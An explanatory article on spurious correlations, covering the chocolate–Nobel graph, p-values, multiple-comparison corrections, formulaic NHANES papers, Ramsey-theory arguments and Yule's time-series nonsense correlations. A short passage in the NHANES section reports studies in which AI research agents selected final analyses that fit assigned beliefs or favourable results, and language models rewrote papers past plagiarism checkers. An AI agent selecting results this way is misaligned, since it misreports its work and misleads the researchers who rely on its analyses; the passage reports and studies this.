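# Spurious correlations: why graphs like chocolate and Nobel Prizes mislead, and how to test them

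## The chocolate and Nobel Prize graph, and what a correlation measures

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between two quantities that does not come from one affecting the other. For instance, the number of breeding storks correlates with human birth rates, although storks don't affect births. Some spurious correlations are flukes that vanish when new data is collected, while others are stable and keep appearing.

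In 2012, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a graph showing that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person. It is the best-known recent example of a spurious correlation, and it makes a good test case because the dataset is small and public and its faults are common.

### What Messerli did

Earlier research had linked flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, green tea and red wine, to slower mental decline in old age. In *Chocolate Consumption, Cognitive Function, and Nobel Laureates*, Franz Messerli (2012), a physician in New York, asked whether such an effect might show up in whole populations. He knew of no public data on the cognitive function of nations, so he used the number of Nobel laureates per head as a stand-in.

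Messerli took the number of laureates per 10 million inhabitants from a Wikipedia list. His chocolate figures, in kilograms per person per year, came from two trade bodies, Chocosuisse and Caobisco, and a German cocoa website. Across 23 countries, the correlation coefficient (r) between the two was 0.791. This coefficient ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. Switzerland ranked first in both. Sweden had 32 laureates, compared with the 14 or so predicted from its chocolate consumption, and when Messerli left Sweden out, r rose to 0.862.

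Messerli wrote that he had chocolate data for 22 countries, and the years he listed for those data also add up to 22 countries, but his graph has 23 labelled points. One country more or less hardly affects a correlation this strong, but the dates are a bigger problem. The prizes go back to 1901, while the chocolate figures come from 2011 for Switzerland, 2010 for fifteen countries, 2004 for five and 2002 for China. Chocolate that people ate in 2010 cannot have helped anyone win a prize in 1921, so anyone who reads the graph causally has to assume that the countries that eat a lot of chocolate today also did so over the past century.

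The biostatistician Thomas Lumley doubted that assumption in StatsChat's *There’s nothing like a good joke* (2012), because consumption in many countries has changed a lot over the period. He also noticed that the Wikipedia list counts a laureate once for each country in the official biography, which can include the country of birth, the country where the laureate worked at the time of the research and a country where they worked later. Messerli also did not specify whether the kilograms include milk and sugar, which is a problem for a hypothesis about flavanols. The website martingrandjean.ch redrew the graph with other published figures. A second Wikipedia page has different laureate counts, the chocolate sources contradict one another, and the points move depending on which figures are used.

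Messerli also used the slope of the line to estimate that raising a country's number of laureates by one would take about 0.4 kg of chocolate per person per year, or 125 million kg a year for the United States. In *Eat more chocolate, win more Nobels?*, Marchione and Ritter (2012) reported this to Associated Press readers as roughly nine Hershey bars each. The estimate gets the units wrong. The vertical axis shows laureates per 10 million people, so an extra 0.4 kg per person goes with one more laureate *for every 10 million inhabitants*. In a country of about 310 million, the same 125 million kg would go with about 31 more laureates.

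It is unclear how seriously he meant it. He wrote that correlation does not prove causation, and that his findings could only generate hypotheses, which would have to be tested in a randomized trial. He had only national averages and did not know what any laureate ate. Yet he judged it "most likely" that chocolate was the cause. He granted that socioeconomic and climatic differences might play some role but held that they could not fully explain the correlation, and he offered no calculation to support this.

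Messerli's tone suggests he was joking. To explain Sweden's position on the graph, he suggested either patriotic bias on the Nobel committee or a national sensitivity to minute amounts of chocolate, and he disclosed a daily chocolate habit, "mostly but not exclusively" Lindt's dark varieties. The journal published the piece in its Occasional Notes, a series for personal experiences and material outside ordinary medical research. PubMed, the index of medical literature, lists it under "Wit and Humor as Topic". Kayser (2012), in *Editors’ pick*, took it as a funny demonstration that all sorts of things correlate. Many later writers, including Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, have treated it as a serious causal claim that needs correcting. The correlation needs an explanation whether or not Messerli was joking.

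### The correlation coefficient

For pairs of values x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means "add up over all the pairs". Five invented countries show how it works. Their mean chocolate consumption is 6 kg and their mean laureate rate is 10.

| Country | Chocolate (x) | Laureates (y) | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
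| A | 2 | 1 | −4 | −9 | 36 |
| B | 4 | 9 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 17 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| E | 10 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The products add up to 72. A product is positive when a country is above average on both quantities or below average on both, so a large positive total means the two move together. The denominator rescales that total. The squared deviations add up to 40 for chocolate and 160 for laureates, so the denominator is the square root of 40 × 160, which is 80, and r = 72/80 = 0.9. If all five points lay exactly on a rising line, r would be 1.

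Swapping x and y in the formula leaves r unchanged, so r doesn't show which quantity affects which. It also doesn't measure steepness. r could be 0.791 whether each extra laureate corresponded to 0.4 kg of chocolate or 4 kg. It measures only straight-line patterns, so a perfect U-shape can have an r of zero. Because the formula multiplies and squares the deviations, a single distant point can have a large influence. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated 19 points with no relationship between x and y, then added a twentieth and found that the correlation grew as they moved it further away. Sweden lowers the correlation in Messerli's graph because it lies off the line that the other countries suggest.

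The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For Messerli's data, that is 0.791², or about 63%. This figure measures how well a line fits the data, and it would be the same even if chocolate had no effect on the brain.

### The p-value, and what it assumes

Researchers usually use the p-value to judge whether chance could explain an r of 0.791. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no association and the test's assumptions held.

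Suppose that chocolate has nothing to do with laureates in the five invented countries, so that any of the five laureate figures could equally well have belonged to any country. The figures can be assigned to the countries in 120 ways. Four of those give an r of 0.9 or higher, and another four give −0.9 or lower, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07. With only five data points, chance produces a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction about one time in fifteen.

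With 23 countries there are far too many arrangements to list, and the standard test uses a formula instead:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Here n is the number of data points. With r = 0.791 and n = 23, the top is 0.791 × √21, or 3.62, and the bottom is √0.374, or 0.612, so t is about 5.9. If there were no association, the probability of a t at least this far from zero in either direction would be about 7 in a million. That fits Messerli's "P<0.0001".

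A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives a range of plausible strengths. Bewick, Cheek and Ball (2003), in *Statistics review 7*, explain the usual method, which first converts r to a scale on which its errors follow a bell curve: z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For the chocolate data, z is 1.074 and its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.224. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of z gives a range from 0.636 to 1.512. Converted back to r, the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.91. The 23 points therefore leave the strength of the correlation fairly uncertain, though on these assumptions zero is well outside the range.

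The p-value of 7 in a million is calculated by assuming that chance alone is at work, so it cannot also be the probability that the graph is a fluke. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists treating a p-value as that probability among common misinterpretations. A tiny p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind it, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. One assumption is that there is no association. Another is that the analyst did not pick this comparison out of many because it looked good. A third is that the data points are independent, meaning that one country's departure from the general pattern carries no information about another's.

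A p-value can be misleading if the data points aren't independent. If each of Messerli's 23 countries were entered twice, the data would contain no new information and r would still be 0.791, but n would rise to 46 and the p-value would drop from 7 in a million to about 6 in 100 billion. Real data sets contain milder versions of the same mistake. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a study of ten people in which r must exceed 0.63 to count as significant. If the researchers measure everyone twice and treat the results as coming from twenty people, the threshold falls to 0.44.

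Bewick, Cheek and Ball's example relates age to blood urea level in 20 hospital patients. Independence is a reasonable assumption for unrelated patients, but much less so for Sweden, Norway and Denmark, which share a good deal of history, climate and diet. It is also hard to say what population the 23 countries are a sample of. Messerli seems to have used the ones for which he could find chocolate figures.

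If someone had drawn 23 unrelated countries and made only this comparison, the test would show that luck is a very poor explanation of the result. The real case falls short of those conditions, though how far is a separate question. Even under those conditions, the test would not explain *why* chocolate consumption and Nobel Prizes are correlated.

### Where a correlation can come from

There are more possible answers to that than the familiar slogan about correlation and causation suggests.

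- Chocolate produces laureates. This is the direct effect that Messerli proposed. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use a definition that makes the claim precise: X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value rather than another would change the distribution of Y. On this reading, a government that got its citizens to eat more chocolate could expect more prizes.

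- The effect runs the other way. Messerli considered two versions. Clever people might know more about the benefits of flavanols and eat dark chocolate on purpose, or a country might celebrate its prizes with chocolate. He thought the second would be transient at most.

- Something else raises both. Wealth is the obvious candidate, and *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) is one of several textbooks to suggest it.

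- Both quantities follow a trend. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that any two series that steadily rise or fall will correlate, whatever they measure. Messerli compared countries with each other rather than following them through time, so this does not apply directly to his graph, but it accounts for a great many others.

- Countries inherited or borrowed both. Neighbouring and related societies resemble each other in hundreds of ways that have no causal connection. Anthropologists know this as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, and Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, argue that it makes correlations between unrelated cultural traits much easier to find than many researchers admit.

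- Both figures have the same denominator. Lumley (2012), in *Even better than chocolate*, divided the number of letters in each country's name by its population and got a correlation of 0.921 with laureates per head. Dividing two unrelated numbers by population makes both of them large in small countries and small in large ones. The effect is probably weaker for chocolate, since bigger countries do eat more of it in total, whereas they do not have proportionally longer names. Lumley thought it likely contributed to Messerli's result, but did not estimate how much.

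- Chance, usually with help from a search. In small samples chance correlations are large when they occur. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated unrelated variables with 15 data points each, and the correlations that passed the usual significance test by luck mostly had a size between 0.5 and 0.75. Someone who tries enough pairs of variables will find a few of these, and people tend to publish the striking ones.

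The first three explanations appear in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two quantities are dependent, then one affects the other or some third thing affects both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen find it implausible that chocolate consumption and Nobel Prizes affect each other in either direction, so they infer a common cause, probably economic. They say this inference rests on background knowledge. All three arrangements can produce the same pattern of chocolate and laureate figures, so nobody could tell them apart from the graph alone, even with perfect data on a million countries.

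### Chance correlations and non-causal associations

People call a correlation "spurious" for two different reasons. A chance correlation exists in the sample but not in the population or process the sample came from, so it should not recur in new data. A non-causal association is real and repeatable, but comes from something other than one quantity affecting the other.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the moon to illustrate two kinds of spurious correlation. In the first, the moon's phase correlates with air quality because of sampling error, and a new sample corrects it. In the second, the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night. Neither affects the other, but the correlation will still hold next century because the moon's phase drives both. Someone could use the brightness of the night to predict the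 tide fairly well, but floodlighting the beach would not change the tide.

It isn't always clear whether a correlation is due to chance. Suppose one cluster of related countries happened to eat a lot of chocolate and do well in science, for unrelated reasons. Next year's figures from the same countries would show the correlation again, but figures from an unrelated part of the world might not. Whether to call the correlation chance depends on which population we mean, so saying that it "should not recur in new data" is useful only if we specify which data.

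Still, the distinction between chance correlations and non-causal associations determines which tests are worth running. To catch a chance correlation, researchers can check data that played no part in finding it. A chance correlation is unlikely to recur there, so either result is informative. The same test can't reveal that an association is non-causal, because such an association will also appear in the new data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that chocolate consumption remains a good predictor of Nobel Prizes even if it has no effect on them. Knowing how much chocolate two unnamed countries eat would therefore help someone guess which has more laureates per head. But deciding whether to subsidise chocolate requires knowing what would happen if consumption changed and everything else stayed the same, which successful guesses don't show.

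The randomized trial that Messerli called for could show whether chocolate itself has an effect, because assigning chocolate at random breaks its connection with wealth and other factors that could affect the result. Researchers can run such a trial on people taking memory tests, but not on nations winning Nobel Prizes. With country data, they have to rely on indirect checks, such as comparing countries of similar wealth or testing whether goods with no conceivable effect on the brain correlate with laureates just as well.

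## Counting the comparisons behind a striking correlation

The p-value of 7 in a million for the chocolate graph is right only if Messerli chose chocolate and laureates in advance and compared nothing else. If he had searched thousands of national statistics for one that matched the Nobel list, an r of 0.791 would be much less surprising. Asking how many comparisons were made to find a correlation is an easy first check, because it takes only a complete count and some arithmetic, with no new data.

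### What a large search turns up

Data dredging means comparing many variables and reporting the pairs that happen to match. Tyler Vigen has done this openly, for fun, since 2014. On his website *Spurious Correlations*, he charts yearly figures that rise and fall together. For example, the distance between Saturn and the moon tracks the number of bachelor's degrees in physical sciences from 2012 to 2021, and the number of films Will Smith appeared in tracks electricity generation in Kosovo.

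In January 2024 Vigen launched *spurious scholar*, a collection of mock research papers that a large language model wrote from 4,731 of these matches. One paper links Google's net income to sales of vinyl records (r = 0.974), and another links the name Jordan to robberies in South Carolina (r = 0.947). Vigen labels every paper as AI-generated and gives the authors names whose initials spell CHATGPT. He prompted the model to sound silly, but he considers realistic AI-written noise a concern for peer review.

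His database has 25,156 variables, and he reports 632,824,336 correlation calculations. That is 25,156 squared, which includes every pair twice and each variable paired with itself. The number of distinct pairs is 25,156 × 25,155 / 2, or about 316 million.

If all these variables were pure noise, with ten yearly values each, about 0.04% of pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.9 in either direction. For r = 0.9 and n = 10, the usual formula gives t = 5.84, and the probability of a t at least that far from zero is about 0.0004. Among 316 million pairs, that amounts to some 120,000. About 14 pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.99, and more than 3 million would meet the "p < 0.01" that Vigen prints on his mock papers.

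His real data probably produce even more matches than noise would, partly because successive years tend to resemble each other. He also admits to deliberately mishandling outliers to make the correlations look stronger. But the noise calculation shows that random data alone could fill a website with correlations above 0.9, without trends or mishandled outliers.

### The largest chance correlation

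Someone who searches for correlations usually reports the strongest one, so it should be compared with the strongest one that the same search would find in noise. Let p be the probability that a noise variable has a correlation of size c or more with the target. For m independent noise variables, the probability that the largest correlation is smaller than c in size is (1 − p)^m. This can be tiny when m is large, even if p is very small.

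The table gives the typical (median) size of the best match for noise variables in a database as large as Vigen's.

| Data points | Best match for one variable among 25,155 others | Best match among all 316 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 23 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Fan, Han and Liu (2014) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*. They generated 60 data points for each of 800 independent noise variables, recorded the largest correlation between the first variable and any of the others, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they did the same with 6,400 variables, the largest correlation tended to be higher. The formula above gives medians of about 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400. If only one correlation had been tested, an r of 0.42 with 60 data points would have a p-value below 0.001.

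They also searched for combinations of variables. With 6,400 variables to choose from, they found a combination of four noise variables that matched the first variable so closely that they called the two practically indistinguishable. If the first variable were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, four irrelevant genes could predict the disease about as well.

If someone had compared Messerli's laureate figures for 23 countries with 25,155 noise variables, the strongest correlation would typically have been about 0.76. Each noise variable has a 7 in a million chance of correlating at least as strongly as chocolate did, at 0.791. The expected number of such matches is therefore about 0.2, and the chance of finding at least one is about 16%, so even a search this large would usually fail. A 50% chance would require about 99,000 noise variables.

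Nothing suggests that Messerli searched like that. He started from research on flavanols, which focused on a few foods, including cocoa. He could have tried green tea and red wine first, or other measures of national intelligence, without mentioning it. But correcting for even a hundred discarded comparisons would raise the p-value only to about 0.0007.

The search explanation is more plausible if the Nobel Prizes, too, were not chosen in advance. Someone who compared every pair of 25,156 noise variables across 23 countries would find about 2,200 correlations as strong as Messerli's. The search explanation is also more plausible if the 23 countries provide less information than 23 independent data points. Still, judging by Messerli's account of how he arrived at the comparison, search alone explains his result poorly.

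### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and the usual threshold of 0.05, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00005. This works because the probability of at least one false alarm can't be greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which here is 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05. This limit holds even if the comparisons overlap.

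For Vigen's 316 million pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is about 1.6 in 10 billion, so with ten yearly values only correlations above roughly 0.9975 pass. The chocolate correlation passes for up to about 7,100 comparisons, so it would fail after a search through 25,155 variables. Bonferroni also misses many real correlations. With only ten data points, a true correlation of 0.9 would almost never pass Vigen's threshold.

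Researchers who expect to find many real associations often use false discovery rate control instead. This method allows some false results but limits their expected share among the reported results, for example to 5%. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of comparisons. The last p-value that meets its threshold counts as a discovery, and so do all those before it.

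Suppose 1,000 comparisons yield 20 results with a p-value of 0.001 or less. Luck alone would produce about one such result, so roughly 5% of the 20 are likely to be false. All 20 pass the Benjamini–Hochberg test, because its threshold for the 20th-smallest p-value is 20 × 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.001. Bonferroni would keep only those below 0.00005. A stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called Benjamini–Yekutieli, remains valid however the comparisons are related, because it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons.

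A permutation test on the largest correlation measures directly what the search would find by luck. To test a search for correlates of Nobel laureates, the analyst would:

1. leave the table of candidate variables as it is and shuffle the laureate figures among the countries
2. correlate the shuffled figures with every candidate and write down the largest correlation
3. repeat this a thousand times or more
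4. work out how often the largest correlation was at least as strong as the real one.

That share is the p-value. With 25,155 noise variables, about 16% of shuffles would reach 0.791, and 5% would exceed 0.82. Shuffling breaks any connection between the candidate variables and the laureates but preserves the connections among the candidates. If many candidates measure nearly the same thing, as income and car ownership might, the search effectively involves fewer comparisons than it appears to. The permutation test accounts for this, unlike the Bonferroni correction. However, the test assumes that the data points are interchangeable, so it is unreliable for yearly figures whose order matters.

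Fan and colleagues used shuffling on gene data from 148 prostate cancer samples. They predicted the activity of one gene from a selection of the others, then checked whether the prediction errors still correlated with any of the 12,718 other genes. The real data had more large correlations than the shuffled data, so chance could not account for all of them.

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) extends the benchmark to searches that combine variables. In gene data from 90 people, an algorithm picked 25 of 47,292 measurements, and the combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of another gene. Fan, Shao and Zhou argue that this figure should be compared with the highest correlation that any combination of 25 would reach if all the measurements were unrelated to that gene. If 0.92 is no higher than the 90th or 95th percentile of that benchmark, they call the result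 a spurious discovery.

The analyst can also reduce the count to one by declaring the hypothesis beforehand, preferably in a dated public register that specifies the variables, the countries and the test. If Messerli had registered his comparison before looking at the figures, the p-value of 7 in a million would need no correction for multiple comparisons. If a hypothesis came out of a search, testing it on fresh data can serve a similar purpose.

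All of these remedies depend on knowing what the analyst tried. Suppose someone compares laureates with 1,000 noise variables, finds one with a p-value of 0.0004 and reports it as if it were the only one tested. A Bonferroni correction with the true count would raise the p-value to 0.4, but with a count of one it changes nothing. False discovery rate control needs the other 999 p-values. A permutation test on the published pair gives about 0.0004 again, because it doesn't repeat the search. Preregistration can also fail if the data are public, because the analyst can look at them before registering the hypothesis.

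### Hidden searches in a health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Anyone can download the results. The latest round covers more than 700 variables, and free software makes it easy to test them one after another.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for papers that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341 papers in 147 journals from January 2014 to 9 October 2024. There were about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the part of 2024 they covered.

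Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, none of which corrected for false discoveries. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to all 28 results together, and 13 survived. With 28 comparisons the extra divisor is 3.93, so the threshold for the 13th smallest p-value is 13 × 0.05 / (28 × 3.93), or 0.0059. That p-value was 0.002, so it passed. The next two were both 0.008 and missed their thresholds of 0.0064 and 0.0068, and all the later ones failed too. Physical activity was the predictor in two of the papers, and the result survived in one and failed in the other.

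The outcome depends heavily on the procedure. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg version would have passed all 28 results, because the largest p-value was 0.044 and the threshold for the largest is always 0.05. Any set of results that are all below 0.05 will pass. This makes the procedure useless for papers selected for significance, because the failed comparisons are missing.

The count of 28 is also almost certainly too low. Suchak and colleagues used the number of published associations because they saw no way to find out how many hypotheses researchers could have tested. If researchers had tested 700 variables unrelated to depression, about 35 would have reached p < 0.05 by chance, more than the 28 published. But fewer than one of the 700 would be expected to fall below 0.001, and 12 of the published results did. So testing 700 unrelated variables could explain the weaker findings but not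 all 28. Some of the associations are probably real, whether or not they are causal.

Researchers can also search for a correlation by varying which years they analyse. Ten two-year survey rounds contain 55 runs of consecutive rounds, and analysing men, women and everyone separately makes 165 possible analyses. Suchak and colleagues found that 10 of 14 papers on one index of inflammation used only part of the available data. Two of these papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had chosen the years after seeing the results, and they made no accusation about any individual paper.

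Some of these papers also duplicate each other. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) searched NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 for matches to a list of 217 exposures and 162 outcomes. It found 411 redundant papers covering 156 exposure-outcome pairings, meaning that several papers had tested the same pairing in the same national population. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled.

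Three of the pairings had six papers each, but each set of six draws on the same survey and often on the same people, so together they add little to what one paper shows. The list also gives researchers 35,154 possible pairings to search. If none of them were related, about 1,760 would still reach p < 0.05.

Maupin and colleagues suspect that AI tools drive much of the growth. They had language models rewrite papers on three of the duplicated topics, and a leading plagiarism checker gave the rewritten versions scores too low to trigger its usual warnings. They could not tell how many of the published duplicates came from paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, and how many came from individuals working alone.

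Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the count to 36 health datasets. They fitted a trend to the number of papers on each dataset from 2014 to 2022 and projected it forward. Paper counts for nine datasets, including NHANES and UK Biobank, exceeded the forecast range, and the papers' titles had become more formulaic. Together, the nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. These figures count papers, not false findings, and some of the growth may have good reasons, such as new data in UK Biobank. Spick and colleagues recommend controlled access to data combined with mandatory registration of the planned analysis. If registration has to come before access, researchers can't look at the data before they register their plan.

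*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) now requires authors who use such datasets to explain how they dealt with multiple testing and to list similar papers. This relies on authors reporting honestly. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers went further and stopped considering NHANES papers that include no additional research. According to Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, the rejection rate for such papers at *PLOS ONE* rose from 40% to 94%. They worry that this will also shut out legitimate exploratory work.

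Testing many links is much less of a problem when researchers report all of them. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* covers more than 100,000 links between exposures and health measures, of which 5,674 passed a Bonferroni correction in results pooled across surveys. Of those, 41% reached p < 0.05 in more than one individual survey, compared with 0.8% of the links that passed neither Bonferroni nor false discovery rate control. The pooled results included the same surveys, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the gap is very large.

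AI agents that carry out whole analyses could log every comparison, but typical systems keep no record of the ones they discard, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). In experiments in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned beliefs to agents and had them explore a dataset. The agents tended to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs, and many of the resulting reports passed a methodological review. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents declined to select favourable results in one setting but did so in up to 100% of analyses in another. The paper proposes correcting an agent's reported p-value based on how prone the agent is to select results. This might work better than asking people how many analyses they ran.

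### Do large databases have to contain spurious correlations?

Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that a large enough database *must* contain arbitrary correlations, whatever the data are about. This is a stronger claim than the noise calculations support. They were responding to Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who had argued in 2008 that with enough data, science could do without causal explanations.

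Their argument uses Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure has to be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. In any group of six people, for instance, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If one of the six is Ann, at least three of the other five must either all know her or all be strangers to her. Suppose three know her. If any two of those three know each other, those two and Ann all know each other. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning, with knowing and not knowing swapped, works if three are strangers to her.

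A related theorem is that every string of nine 0s and 1s contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such digits, but adding a 0 to the end makes positions 1, 5 and 9 match, and adding a 1 makes positions 3, 6 and 9 match.

Calude and Longo apply Ramsey's theorem to databases. A rule might sort pairs or larger sets of data into a fixed number of types, such as "correlated" and "not correlated". For any such rule, a large enough database will contain a group of any chosen size in which all the pairs or sets are of the same type. This is true even of data produced by tossing coins, so the pattern need not mean anything. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Since nearly all long strings of digits are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much, they conclude that the overwhelming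 majority of correlations are spurious.

The theorems are correct, but they don't guarantee the kind of correlation that misleads people. If we call two of Vigen's variables matched when their correlation is stronger than 0.9, a standard bound guarantees a group of at least nine variables in which either every pair is matched or no pair is. The theorem therefore holds even if no two variables in the group are matched. Mathematicians also mostly don't know how large a database must be to guarantee a bigger pattern. For ten equal digits at equal distances, even the conjectured upper limit on the length required is 2^100 digits, and the proven limit is far higher.

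The inference from random strings to real databases is even weaker. Most possible strings are random, but the data in real databases isn't picked at random from all possible strings. Records of weather, health or national economies have a lot of structure, so we can't infer what share of the correlations in those records are spurious from the share of possible strings that are random.

Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, try to make the idea practical by treating only patterns beyond the guaranteed minimum as potentially meaningful. If every pair in a large dataset is either related or unrelated, at least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, with all three pairs related or all three unrelated. But random data often exceed that minimum. If one pair in ten is related purely by chance, about 73% of trios will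 be uniform, nearly all of them because none of their pairs are related. Exceeding the minimum is therefore weak evidence, and Pawliuk and Waddell also compare their data with random networks.

A geometric guarantee does apply to Vigen's charts. Subtracting the average from a variable's ten yearly values gives a direction in nine-dimensional space, and r is the cosine of the angle between two such directions. Only a limited number of directions can all be far apart, so with 25,156 variables at least one pair must have a correlation of 0.78 or stronger, positive or negative, whatever the variables are. With 23 data points per variable, many more directions can be far apart, and the Welch bound, a standard result on how far apart they can be, guarantees only a pair at about 0.36 or stronger.

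Calude and Longo's warning that more data means more meaningless correlations is therefore right about adding variables, but adding data points has the opposite effect. Among 316 million pairs of noise variables, the highest correlation is typically 0.995 with ten data points per variable and only 0.19 with a thousand.

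## Testing correlations between quantities that change over time

Extra data points shrink chance correlations only if each one adds new information. Yearly figures often add little, because this year's value tends to be close to last year's. Statisticians call this tendency autocorrelation, and it can make the usual p-value far too small.

### Yule's marriages and deaths

The British statistician Udny Yule gave the classic example in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). From 1866 to 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell. The correlation between them over those 46 years was r = 0.9512. For unrelated quantities, the usual formula gives r a standard error of 1/√46, or 0.1474, so this result is 6.45 standard errors from zero. Yule considered the correlation "simply sheer nonsense", even though he put the odds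 against chance at many millions to one.

Yule imagined an enthusiast arguing that the progress of science had reduced both church weddings and deaths. He rejected that argument. He also disliked the common explanation that both quantities depend on time, because time by itself causes nothing. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record.

The standard test assumes that every year's figures come from the same pool, and that a high figure one year doesn't make a high figure more likely the next. Neither is true here. In the first 23 years, only one death rate was below the average for the whole period, and in the last 23 only five were above it. Still, it isn't obvious that this could matter so much, since even doubling the standard error would leave the correlation clearly significant.

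Yule used two sine waves of the same length, one a quarter of a wave behind the other, to show how badly the test can fail. Over a full wave, their correlation is zero. But if a wave lasts for centuries and the records cover only a few decades, each curve is almost a straight line over that period. If both lines rise or both fall, r is close to 1, and if one rises while the other falls, r is close to −1. Each case covers half of the wave, so a window of a few decades placed at random nearly always gives a correlation close to 1 or −1, even though the true value is zero.

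Lengthening the window reduces misleading correlations surprisingly slowly. Yule tried windows of up to nine-tenths of a wave, and at every length the most common correlations were the furthest from zero that the window could produce. He also tried two waves with a true correlation of 0.5, and about one in eight windows covering a fifth of a wave gave a correlation below −0.8.

Real data don't follow sine waves, so Yule also ran experiments with playing cards. He drew cards to get random numbers from −9 to 9 and made three kinds of series: the numbers themselves, their running totals, and smoother series in which successive *changes* also resemble each other. He then correlated unrelated stretches of ten values. Two batches of running totals gave rather different results, so he repeated the running-total experiment with numbered cardboard wads from shotgun cartridges. The table shows how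 many of the 600 correlations of each kind were strong, whether positive or negative.

| Type of series | Stronger than 0.8 | Stronger than 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4 | 1 |
| Running totals | 71 | 16 |
| Smoother series | 349 | 220 |

More than a third of the correlations between the smoother series were stronger than 0.9, which helps explain why the lines in Vigen's ten-year charts match so well.

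### Random walks

Yule's running totals are random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. For example, a person follows a random walk if they toss a coin every minute and move one pace forward for heads and one back for tails. Their positions depend on each other even though the steps are independent, because each step shifts every later position.

In *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017) proved that as two independent random walks get longer, the standard deviation of their correlation approaches about 0.49 rather than zero. In their simulations of 10,000-step walks, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 independent data points, that range would be about −0.02 to 0.02.

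More data doesn't prevent chance correlations between random walks, because a long walk has large, slow swings that can line up by luck, just as a short one does. If we shrink both axes by suitable amounts, a walk of 10,000 steps behaves much like one of 100, and shrinking the axes doesn't change r.

Meanwhile, the correlation needed for statistical significance falls as the number of data points rises, so false alarms become more common. With ten data points, a little over a quarter of Yule's running totals were significant at the 5% level. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 points each, and about three-quarters of the pairs were significant. The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, compared with about 0.8 if the test were valid. They estimated that t would have to exceed 11.2, rather than the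 usual 2, to give a false alarm rate of 5%. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, 96% of the regressions looked significant.

The econometrician Peter Phillips explained these results mathematically in 1986. He proved that in regressions between independent random walks, the t statistic and the related F statistic grow without limit as the sample grows. A researcher who collected more years of data to check such a regression would usually get a smaller p-value, even though the two series were unrelated.

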